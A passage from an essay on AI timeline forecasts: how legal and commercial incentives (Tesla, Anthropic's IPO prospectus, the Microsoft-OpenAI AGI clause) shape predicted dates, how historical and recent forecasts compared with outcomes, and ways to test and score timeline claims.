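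Regulators have mostly challenged Tesla's claims about what its cars could do rather than its predictions of when they would do it. In September 2024, federal prosecutors and the SEC were investigating whether Tesla had misled the public about its Autopilot driving software, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Defeats Investor Lawsuit Over Musk's Autopilot Marketing* (2024). California's Department of Motor Vehicles ruled in December 2025 that Tesla had marketed "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" misleadingly. The department threatened to suspend Tesla's sales licence for 30 days but decided not to after Tesla changed its marketing.

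Musk got into trouble much faster over a different forecast. His 2018 settlement with the SEC, over his tweet that he had secured funding to take Tesla private, required him to get approval before publishing important information about the company. In February 2019 he tweeted, without approval, that Tesla would make around 500,000 cars that year. The SEC asked a judge to hold him in contempt, and in April he agreed to have a lawyer check his statements on a list of topics, including production forecasts, before he published them. The SEC did not have to wait until the end of the year or prove what Musk believed, because he had broken a rule about how he could make such announcements.

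### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering on 26 October 2026, so the safe harbor did not cover its statements about the future. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors fill 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic used 69,800 words on risks, more than four times as many as Meta had.

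Anthropic presented its drastic predictions in this section as possibilities. It warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that AI progress might outrun the company's ability to test and safeguard new models. None of the passages Ortutay quotes includes a date for powerful AI. The only dated AI forecast in her article is Amodei's September warning that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the internet. Meanwhile, Anthropic was still telling readers on its website to expect powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027.

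Anthropic also told investors that its leaders' public positions could hurt the business, so an executive's warnings about AI can become a risk the company has to disclose. The company listed Amodei's reputation among the risks in its filing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warned that its views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*).

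The closest thing to a timeline concerned AI's effect on Anthropic's own research. Its safety policy has a threshold for when AI doubles the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have before. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, followed the relevant paragraph through three versions of the prospectus:

| Version | What Anthropic told investors |
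|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | This had already happened in the past, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, judging by what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress |

The second version described the hypothetical risk as something that had happened. Companies have good reason to make such changes, because the Ninth Circuit has allowed investors to sue over warnings that described an existing problem as only a possibility.

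The third version was partly a forecast. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to have met the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic count a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed. But Zinner points out that Anthropic didn't tell investors which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when it expected it.

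Competition could explain the missing date even without any fear of lawsuits. METR, which reviewed Anthropic's evidence, was not allowed to publish some of the company's forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. Competitors might learn from a precise forecast which methods were working.

The timeline in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the date for AI that improves itself as "20XX?". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks building such AI is the company's core plan, and reports its claim that it will lose to rivals if it fails. Mowshowitz also estimates that Anthropic has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing. Some of that will serve existing customers, but if the plan depends on self-improving AI arriving before the payments are due, Anthropic has a deadline even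 if it never announces a date.

Shareholders would have few ways to punish Amodei for a missed date. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that gives a company controlled by the founders 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a separate trust can choose most of the board. Ordinary investors can sell their shares or sue. Once Anthropic's shares are listed, the safe harbor would cover its new forecasts, so it could name a date on a call with investors at less legal risk than in the prospectus.

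### Microsoft and the AGI clause

For years, OpenAI's most important commercial contract depended on when AGI arrived but did not specify a date. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to its technology, except for AGI. OpenAI defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, and its nonprofit board would decide when the company had built one.

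This gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it. The Information reported in 2024 that the companies had also agreed to a financial test, which required the technology to be capable of generating about $100 billion in profits. Profits are easier to measure than intelligence, but a very capable system might earn little in its first year, and a less capable one might eventually earn $100 billion. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called companies' own claims to have reached AGI "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

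OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms for their partnership on 28 October 2025, the same day as OpenAI's livestream about its research goals. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032, even after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel confirmed AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI.

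The panel of experts addressed the weakness in OpenAI's later announcement of its research intern, which left the company to judge its own success. But the experts would still have had to agree on what AGI was, and a great deal of money would have depended on their answer.

The panel was part of the agreement for six months. On 27 April 2026 the companies changed the agreement again, and The Decoder reported that the AGI clause was gone. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence until 2032, and OpenAI pays it a share of revenue until 2030. OpenAI (2026) said the new terms offered "greater predictability". The 2030 and 2032 dates are contractual commitments, not forecasts of AGI, and neither company has to decide whether AGI exists to honour them.

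The clause's removal is weak evidence that at least one of the companies saw a real risk of a dispute by the early 2030s. If both had thought AGI was many decades away, they could have left the clause alone, since it would probably never have mattered. But they renegotiated several other terms at the same time, including OpenAI's freedom to sell through other cloud companies, and either side may have given up the clause in exchange for something else.

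### Paying for the milestone

Tesla has also tied Musk's pay to technical milestones. Under a plan shareholders approved in November 2025, he can earn shares over ten years if Tesla reaches a series of market values and operating goals. The operating goals in Tesla's filing include a million robotaxis in commercial operation, 10 million active subscriptions to its self-driving software and a million humanoid robots.

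In 2019 Musk predicted a million robotaxis for 2020. Tesla's pay plan gives him until 2035. That deadline may include plenty of slack, so it doesn't show when he expects to succeed, but Tesla's board evidently didn't need his earlier timetable to design an incentive. The plan rewards him for delivering the robotaxis and doesn't penalize him for predicting them too early. Announcing them isn't enough to earn the reward, although an exciting announcement could help him meet the plan's market-value goals if its effect on the share price lasted.

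Tesla's software goal counts subscriptions to a system that provides "autonomous or similar functionality" under specified conditions, so Musk could meet it without achieving the complete autonomy he predicted in 2015.

### Caution, vagueness and silence

The law's effect on an announcement depends on whether the company is already listed or is going public. A listed company can name an early date fairly safely if it publishes specific warnings with it. In the earlier example, this reduces the penalty L and makes the two-year date more attractive. L is higher during an initial public offering, so a vague statement or none at all becomes the better choice. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that silence violates the main part of Rule 10b-5 on false statements only if it makes something else the company said misleading.

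Congress protected forecasts because, without the safe harbor, companies might tell investors nothing about their plans for fear that every delay would bring a lawsuit. Investors learn more from an honest goal that fails than from silence. But the safe harbor doesn't require a company to give probabilities, and if a company published a 30% chance, plaintiffs could compare that number with its internal emails. A general warning that results may differ is safer for the company, but investors learn much less from it.

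The 1995 act also says that its safe harbor creates no duty to update a forward-looking statement, so a company that has come to doubt an old date can often leave it standing. Admitting the delay may lower its share price at once, as Hendricks and Singhal found for late products, and repeating a date it no longer believes carries legal risk. Its lawyers may therefore think it safest to stop mentioning the date without ever withdrawing it, which leaves investors to work out whether it still applies.

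## Forecasts compared with what happened

If incentives distort predicted dates, people who profit from early dates should give earlier dates than others and be wrong more often. For most of AI's history, its best-known builders predicted dates that were far too early. Since early 2025, though, forecasters with little to gain from an early date have made the larger errors, by underestimating progress.

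### The first AI forecasts

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first AI programs, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, predicted that researchers would largely solve the problem of creating AI within a generation. In 1970 he reportedly said that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website that collects failed forecasts, lists all four.

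IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, 39 years after the forecast that a computer would do so within ten. Machines still could not do all human work in 1985, the deadline Simon had set. The 1970 forecast is the least reliably sourced of the four, because it comes from a magazine article and Minsky denied having said it.

These men worked in laboratories that needed government money, so they gained from seeming close to success. They also had honest reasons for optimism. Simon and Newell's program had proved theorems in logic, which most people find hard, so it was natural to assume that programs would soon do things people find easy, such as recognising a face.

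Simon and Minsky predicted AI within twenty years, but most of their colleagues expected it to take longer. In the early 1970s, the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 67 computer scientists, most of whom did not expect human-level AI by 2014. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* finds that public statements from before 1980 were more optimistic than later ones, but that answers to a larger early survey were not. Public predictions like Simon's and Minsky's came from a few experts and don't show what most experts expected.

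### Ninety-five predictions

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) was the first serious attempt to look beyond the famous cases. It used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, using the year the speaker gave with 50% likelihood or the middle of the range if the speaker gave one.

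Gaps of fifty years between expert predictions were common. Human-level AI can arrive only once, so most of the predictions had to be wrong. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 predictions (39%) by journalists, writers and other non-experts.

Most of the non-experts had no career in AI to protect, yet their predictions clustered around twenty years away at least as strongly as the experts' did. This counts against the popular explanation that researchers favor that distance because it makes their work sound relevant but is too far off for anyone to prove them wrong during their current careers. People may simply choose twenty years as a round number when they think something is not close but expect to live to see it.

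By 2012, 15 of the predictions had failed, and most of those had put AI about as far away as newer predictions did. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a sign that the newer predictions probably suffered from the same errors. That suspicion is reasonable, but the similar distances alone can't establish it. If people predict every year that AI is twenty years away, one of those predictions will eventually be right, and the failure of predictions from 1985 doesn't show whether the latest one is.

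Another suspicion, called the Maes-Garreau law, is that AI researchers predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala tested this on 55 predictions for which they could estimate how long the predictor would live. Only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the law were true, older predictors should also expect shorter waits, but AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a reanalysis of the same collection, found almost no correlation between age and predicted wait (−0.017, where −1 would be a perfect inverse correlation).

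Armstrong and Sotala argued that we shouldn't expect experts to be good at predicting when AI will arrive. People learn to predict well by making many similar predictions and soon seeing the results, as weather forecasters do. AI researchers were predicting a machine that had never existed, and most would never get any feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished progress that needs only work and money ("grind") from progress that needs a new idea ("insight"). Project managers can usually estimate fairly well how long grind will take. Many predictors treated AI as grind by assuming it would arrive once computers reached a certain speed, but they seldom showed that no new ideas were needed.

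The paper concludes that people should be much less certain about any date for AI. This was sound advice in 2012, yet the median of the 95 dates was 2030, and in early December 2026 the Metaculus estimate for general AI was April 2030. Someone who had planned on the median despite this advice would now look rather well prepared. This is partly luck, because the median mixes predictions from different decades and depends on how Armstrong turned vague phrases into years. Still, a set of predictions can have a sensible median even when the predictions disagree wildly and many have failed.

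### Optimists who choose the field

AI Impacts cut the collection from 95 predictions to 65 by removing duplicates, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and surveys that the original had counted as one prediction. It also recorded a different date for each statement: the year by which the statement implies AI is more likely than not. If someone says AI will come "within 100 years", AI Impacts recorded a date 100 years away, while Armstrong and Sotala's method might record one 50 years away. The median date in the AI Impacts version was 2037.

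The predictions made since 2000 differ greatly between groups:

| Who made the prediction | Number of people | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 |
| Researchers working on AGI | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Everyone else | 6 | 2101 |

The researchers with the most to gain from AGI being close named dates 18 years earlier than other AI researchers did. The groups were so small that the exact size of the gap means little, but it is in the direction the incentive explanation predicts.

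We would also expect this if everybody were honest, because of the selection that made Lifland wary of short timelines in 2021. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that this selection happens twice, when optimists go into AI and when the most optimistic of them choose to work on AGI. Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 students are equally well informed and honest about their forecasts. Half expect AI in 20 years and half in 60, so their average is 40 years. If 3% of the first group and 1% of the second become AI researchers, the field will have 1,500 people who expect 20 years and 500 who expect 60, for an average of 30. If the optimists are then three times as likely to give interviews, 90% of the people interviewed will say 20 years, and the average in the newspapers will be 24 years, 16 fewer than the students' average.

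Some evidence supports the interview stage of this process. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people who hadn't volunteered their views, and found that the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later. The gap varied between groups. AI researchers interviewed for one survey gave a median of 2062, compared with 2051 in public statements, but the median for AGI researchers was two years earlier in that survey than in their public statements. The true gap may also be larger than a decade, because someone who says publicly that AI will exist by 2060 may think it is more likely than not by 2040, and the collection of statements would record only 2060.

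AI Impacts estimated that selection had made published predictions decades too early, but it couldn't rule out that AGI researchers knew more than everyone else. That possibility looks stronger now. If the current Metaculus estimate is about right, the AGI researchers' median prediction will have been three years too late and the other AI researchers' about two decades too late. AGI work may have attracted people who had noticed something others had missed, as well as people who were optimistic by temperament.

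### How late other builders are

AGI has no agreed arrival date to compare with these predictions, but ordinary products and buildings do get finished, and their completion dates give some idea of how much their builders usually underestimate the time needed.

In *The Dynamics of Crowdfunding* (2014), Ethan Mollick examined 381 design and technology projects on Kickstarter, a website where people pay in advance for products that don't exist yet. More than 75% of the projects delivered later than their founders had promised. Very few looked like frauds, since the founders of only 14 of the 381 projects (under 4%) had refunded their backers or stopped answering them. Projects that raised more money tended to run later. A founder who had planned to make a few hundred gadgets might have to make ten thousand.

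Large projects also rarely go as forecast. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies such projects, and the journalist Dan Gardner report that only 8.5% of more than 16,000 projects met both their budget and their schedule.

People have long argued about whether planners who underestimate costs are mistaken or lying. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl found that nearly nine in ten of 258 transport projects had cost more than planned. Across all 258, costs averaged 28% above the estimates, and the estimates had not improved in seventy years. The researchers argued that honest mistakes would have shrunk as planners learned from them, so planners were probably understating costs deliberately to get their projects approved.

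The overruns have other possible explanations. The planning fallacy persists even in people with a good deal of experience, at least among students. Governments also tend to approve the proposals that look cheapest for what they offer, and many of those will look cheap because their planners happened to underestimate the cost. Approved projects would then often overrun even if the planners were honest, just as newspapers can be full of early dates even if the researchers are honest.

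These projects therefore give a strong reason to expect that anyone who announces a date for something they are building will be late, but a much weaker reason to think they were dishonest. The projects also mostly involve slow, laborious work. A railway tunnel may take twice as long as planned, but engineers know that tunnels are possible.

### Eighteen months of surprises

That record made it sensible to push back any date an AI company gave in early 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked how forecasts had done over the following 18 months and found that company leaders had been too early, but only a little. Todd says you would have done pretty well by reading "in six months" as "in six to 18 months".

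Everyone else mostly underestimated progress. AI researchers expected too little, and the general public and superforecasters expected even less. Superforecasters are people chosen for their unusually accurate forecasting records. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that most of those on the panel whose forecasts Todd used had finished in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament run for the US intelligence agencies.

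That panel, known as LEAP, has asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts since June 2025. Todd, who helped to found the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, joined it in August 2025. His results include his own misses:

| What the forecast was about | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% solved by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
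| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most people: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most people: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the current rate | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

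Todd's forecasts in the first two rows were higher than most people's, so the typical panellist was further off. He expected AI to reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, and AI came close to that score more than three years early. He did better on the software tasks, forecasting six hours by the end of 2026. His median revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may turn out to be too optimistic.

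Todd gives two reasons why the forecasts were too slow. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether it would continue at the new rate or return to the old one. He often guessed halfway between the two, which is reasonable under uncertainty but means the guess will be wrong in either case.

His other mistake was to think of test scores in percentage points, when early progress on a test is closer to doubling. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. A forecast that adds two points every six months would put it at 10% two years after the start, but it will be 32% if it keeps doubling.

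The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts was surveying researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Its report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, describes the survey as the largest of its kind at the time. According to Todd, the researchers' median date for AI solving a famous unsolved mathematics problem was about 2054. The question's examples were the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of these problems, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow.

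Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. LEAP's experts had been less pessimistic than the surveyed researchers, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help to solve it, by 2040. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who had predicted it, and Marcus had called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

Armstrong and Sotala had used another of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, as their example of an insight when nobody could predict when it would come. AI helped prove the hypothesis in November 2026. They were right about that unpredictability, but the uncertainty they recommended also allows for things happening much sooner than expected.

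### How AI 2027 has done

The scenario *AI 2027* gave dates and numbers for enough developments that people can compare its pace with that of real events. By August 2026, its authors estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 80%, developments that take ten months in the scenario would take twelve and a half months in reality.

That figure depends on the averaging method. In their first grading, in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58% to 66% when they averaged over categories of prediction, but a mean of 75% and a median of 84% when they counted each prediction separately. They thought the lower figures were more meaningful. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Finds "AI 2027" Forecast Broadly on Track for Capabilities* (2026) reports that Johannes Haus, a consultant who independently broke the scenario into 66 testable hypotheses, had estimated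 about 70% until METR's recent report on Anthropic's progress.

The scenario put the largest AI company's revenue at an annual rate of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. According to Newsroom America's summary of its analysis, MIT Technology Review judged the scenario largely right about revenue, electricity use, spending on data centres and AI's skill at programming and hacking, but badly wrong about social, economic and regulatory effects. For example, in the scenario China's government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026, and nothing like that seems to have happened.

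Progress at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace means the forecast was too fast, as the authors expected when they chose their most likely year over their later medians. But their error was smaller than the one most superforecasters made on the measures Todd checked.

### What the surveyed experts were asked

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, and their forecasts weren't always too late. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, published in Asterisk, Scott Alexander compared the first survey's forecasts of 32 specific milestones with what had happened six years later. Alexander, who later worked on *AI 2027*, found it hard to conclude anything except that the 352 researchers had been about right.

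AI researchers' dates for human-level AI have been much less steady. In the 2022 survey, they gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that a year later, after the release of ChatGPT, the date was 2047. The later survey asked a different group of respondents when every occupation would be fully automatable, and their even-odds year was 2116. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job, so a change of wording moved the date by 69 years.

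*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the selection of optimists. That selection makes the recent misses more surprising. These researchers had built careers on AI, so their interests and the enthusiasm that drew them to the field should have led them to predict earlier dates, but they still expected the mathematics result 28 years too late.

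Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked its panel when it expected AGI. It defined AGI as a system on sale to the public that does at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than nine out of ten professionals, at no more than five times the cost of a human. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a median year of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

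The institute first asked how likely it was that most of the panel would agree, at some time before 2100, that AGI existed. The median answer was 80%. It then asked for those years on the assumption that this would happen. Combining the 80% chance with the 50% conditional chance of AGI by 2050 gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The experts put the conditional chance at 75% by 2065, so their unconditional chance probably reaches 50% around 2057. The institute's heading for the result gives 2050 and omits the condition.

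The question also concerns what other panellists will say, and LEAP had misreported answers to this kind of question before. In the panel's first results, the average expert thought that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that a scenario of rapid progress best matched reality. The institute reported this as a probability of rapid progress. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) objected that nobody had asked the experts for a probability, and the institute corrected its wording. The two measures differ because an expert could be sure that progress will be middling and still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid.

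In the same survey as the AGI question, experts expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and superforecasters expected 3.5 hours. The best measured result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that an Anthropic model had reached 3.1 hours. Most of the progress the panel had expected over about eight months arrived within three weeks.

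Superforecasters may be catching up. Over nine months, they raised their estimate of AI's effect on society by 2040 about twice as much as experts did, the Forecasting Research Institute found. They now expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably in 2028, while experts expect this in 2030 and the public in 2037.

### How far to trust the recent record

Eighteen months is a short time, and the misses in Todd's table are not independent. Most came from misjudging whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. It did, so nearly everyone who had doubted it was wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue together. If it had stopped, the same people would have looked right on every row, and the company leaders wrong. Superforecasters probably rely on past rates of change, which usually works well but will work badly whenever a trend speeds up.

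Forecasters look more accurate in another survey. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts with results at the end of 2025. Respondents expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. They underestimated the result on a test of simple computer tasks, forecasting 60% when it was 72.6%, and missed by more on a hacking test, forecasting 62% when it was 82%. Todd's panel, by contrast, seems to have underestimated progress on FrontierMath, so accuracy depends a good deal on who is asked and when.

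Epoch AI also found that people who expected AGI early predicted the next year's test scores about as accurately as those who expected it late. This counts against two explanations for short timelines. If short timelines came mainly from hype, the people who held them should have overestimated the scores, and if they came from better understanding, those people should have been more accurate than the rest.

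An AI can do well on any of these tests without being AGI. It can solve nearly every problem in FrontierMath and still fail at parts of an office job, so a mathematics score doesn't refute someone who predicted in May 2026 that AGI would arrive in 2050. The economy has changed more slowly than test scores. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found a similar split in an earlier tournament with cash prizes, where forecasters underestimated progress on tests but overestimated the growth of computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Company leaders may therefore deserve more trust when they predict what a model will be able to do than when they predict what will happen to jobs.

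Todd's rule for reading the leaders is also generous. It allows six months to become 18, up to three times the predicted wait. At that ratio, a forecast of four years could take twelve, which is more than a little too early. Amodei's forecast about code fits the rule if it was about Anthropic alone, but not if it was about everyone, as reporters assumed.

Todd also had views to defend. In March 2025 he had argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and readers accused him of believing company hype. The conclusion that he should have been bolder is convenient for him. However, he did publish his worst misses, and he had less room to pick flattering questions because other people had written LEAP's in advance.

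Critics of the industry also keep records, some of which can only make forecasters look bad. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions sorts its entries into "closed (falsified)" and "open", with no category for forecasts that came true. Its compilers also add deadlines that the forecasters did not set. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng said that any mental task taking a person less than a second could probably be automated "either now or in the near future". The archive lists this as a failed prediction for 2021.

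AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is fairer, since it counts successes and leaves open forecasts out of its score. On 4 September 2026 it reported that one of five settled forecasts had come true. But its compilers choose the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be extreme. Some of the grading is also odd. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, so hospitals should stop training them. AI Forecast Ledger marks this as a miss because the number of American radiologists grew. That growth shows that the advice was bad, but it doesn't measure how well AI reads scans.

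The ledger's one success was a forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It comes from a bet between the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, in which Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more and Christiano put it at 8%, so the forecaster may well have thought the event unlikely. Five forecasts is also a very small sample. If half of all loud predictions about AI came true, a random five would still include at most one success about 19% of the time.

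## Ways to test a timeline claim

People have to decide how far to trust a predicted date long before it arrives. Forecasters and critics suggest checking whether the speaker defines the milestone, gives a probability, compares the project with similar ones, and makes smaller predictions that come due sooner. They also suggest checking whether the speaker keeps a public record of revisions, accepts an outside judge, bets on the date, and acts as if the date were real. A promoter can get around any one of these checks, but getting around several at once is hard.

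### Definitions and scores

If the speaker defines the milestone in advance, they can't decide afterwards what they meant. Mowshowitz lists six things people may be predicting when they discuss AI timelines, including an AI with particular abilities, effects in the physical world, the point after which humans can no longer change the outcome, and human extinction. A speaker can still game a definition by giving a modest milestone an impressive name, or by choosing a milestone that only their company's staff can check.

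If the speaker also gives probabilities, other people can score the claims. Suppose a founder makes ten claims, each at 70%, and four come true. The gap between the stated probability and the outcome is 0.3 for each hit and 0.7 for each miss. The Brier score is the average of the squared gaps, which here is (4 × 0.09 + 6 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.33. Lower is better, so the founder did worse than someone who knew nothing and always said 50%, who would have scored 0.25.

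A poor record could be bad luck. A calibrated speaker who makes ten unrelated claims at 70% confidence will get four or fewer right about 5% of the time, so a reader who checks twenty such speakers should expect to find about one with a record that poor.

The founder could improve the score without becoming a better forecaster by adding ten nearly certain claims at 95%, such as that the company will release another model this year. If all ten came true, the score over the twenty claims would fall to about 0.17. Brier scores are therefore a fair way to compare people only if they answered the same questions.

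### What one missed date shows

Most speakers have made too few dated claims for a useful score, so critics often judge them on a single miss. Suppose a speaker is equally likely to be calibrated or a promoter. The calibrated speaker makes claims at 50% confidence and misses half of them, while the promoter misses 90%. One miss raises the chance that the speaker is a promoter from 50% to only 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or 64%, because calibrated speakers often miss too.

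Three misses raise the chance to 0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.5³), or 85%, if they are independent, but often they are not. A speaker who predicts advances in programming, mathematics and office work may be relying on the same trend for all three, and if that trend stops, the three misses are little more informative than one.

A single hit would change the estimate more than a single miss, reducing the chance that the speaker is a promoter from 50% to 17%. A miss would matter less if the speaker had called the date a stretch goal. If an honest speaker had a 20% chance of meeting such a goal, a miss would raise the chance that the speaker is a promoter only to 53%.

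"Promoter" here just means someone whose dates usually fail, whether or not they are sincere.

### Greenblatt's test of Anthropic's date

In late 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examined Anthropic's statement that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. His analysis shows how much an outsider can do to test a timeline claim before the predicted date arrives.

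Greenblatt started with the definition. Nobody can directly measure whether an AI matches a Nobel Prize winner, so he asked what such a system would be able to do. He concluded that it could carry out virtually all AI research without human help, at least as fast as people would. He thought it could also do virtually all the remote scientific work at any one company in most fields, and most white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

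Greenblatt took "early 2027" to mean the first third of the year but allowed the first half. If AI is obviously incapable of these things at the start of July 2027, the prediction has failed. AI research should be the easiest of the three to judge, at least for people inside AI companies, because those companies will try to automate it as soon as they can. Other employers may take longer to adopt even a very capable system.

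Anthropic had given no clear probability, so he assumed about 50%. He didn't think one such miss should change people's minds much, but he wanted the prediction's supporters to admit it.

He then worked backwards from March 2027 to see what would have to happen first. He started from the timeline in *AI 2027*, in which AI reaches roughly this level in September 2027. He judged that real AI in October 2025 was where the scenario had put it in June 2025. That left 27 months of the scenario to fit into 17 months, so each stage had to take about 60% as long.

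| Date | How much AI speeds up the company's engineers | What AI can usually do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | Engineering tasks of about 1.5 hours |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | | Virtually all research engineering |
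| February 2027 | | Virtually all AI research |
| March 2027 | | Powerful AI |

Greenblatt expected progress to be three to four times slower than this. He thought December 2026 would look like the table's description of March 2026, with engineers working about 1.75 times as fast and AI completing tasks that take nearly a day.

Intermediate predictions help test a timeline claim only if the two sides disagree about them. Greenblatt and Anthropic both expected AI to write more code in 2026, so counting lines of code could not show who was right. They would probably have disagreed about whether AI could do months of an engineer's work by September. A promoter can game this test by offering only predictions that everyone expects to come true.

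Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, mainly because the known trends were much too slow. He thought reaching it by then would probably take a breakthrough that greatly sped up progress, and that such breakthroughs happen closer to once a decade than once every couple of years. At one a decade, the chance of at least one in the sixteen months to March 2027 would be about 12%. The breakthrough would also have to be big enough and come early enough, so 6% is reasonable on those assumptions.

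He also said in advance what would change his mind. If the table proved right up to June 2026, he would raise his 6% to about 15%. If 2026 went as he expected, he would move his own forecast slightly later.

The main weakness of Greenblatt's table is that Anthropic never agreed to it. The company had published almost no predictions for early 2026, so Greenblatt had to guess what it expected. If the checkpoints aren't met, Anthropic can reply that it always expected a sudden jump.

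### The checkpoints in late 2026

AI has progressed faster than the trends Greenblatt relied on. He extrapolated METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time, to 16 hours by the end of 2026. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours. The same trend predicted a time horizon of three hours at 80% reliability by the end of the year, and Todd reports that AI reached this in April. Greenblatt also expected AI companies' revenue to reach an annual rate of about $100 billion by May 2027, and OpenAI and Anthropic together reached that rate by July 2026.

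The comparison between 16 and 27 hours is rough. METR added longer and harder tasks to its tests in November. As of January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so 27 hours might be 12 or 62. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so METR's estimate of the pace is more reliable than its estimate of any one horizon.

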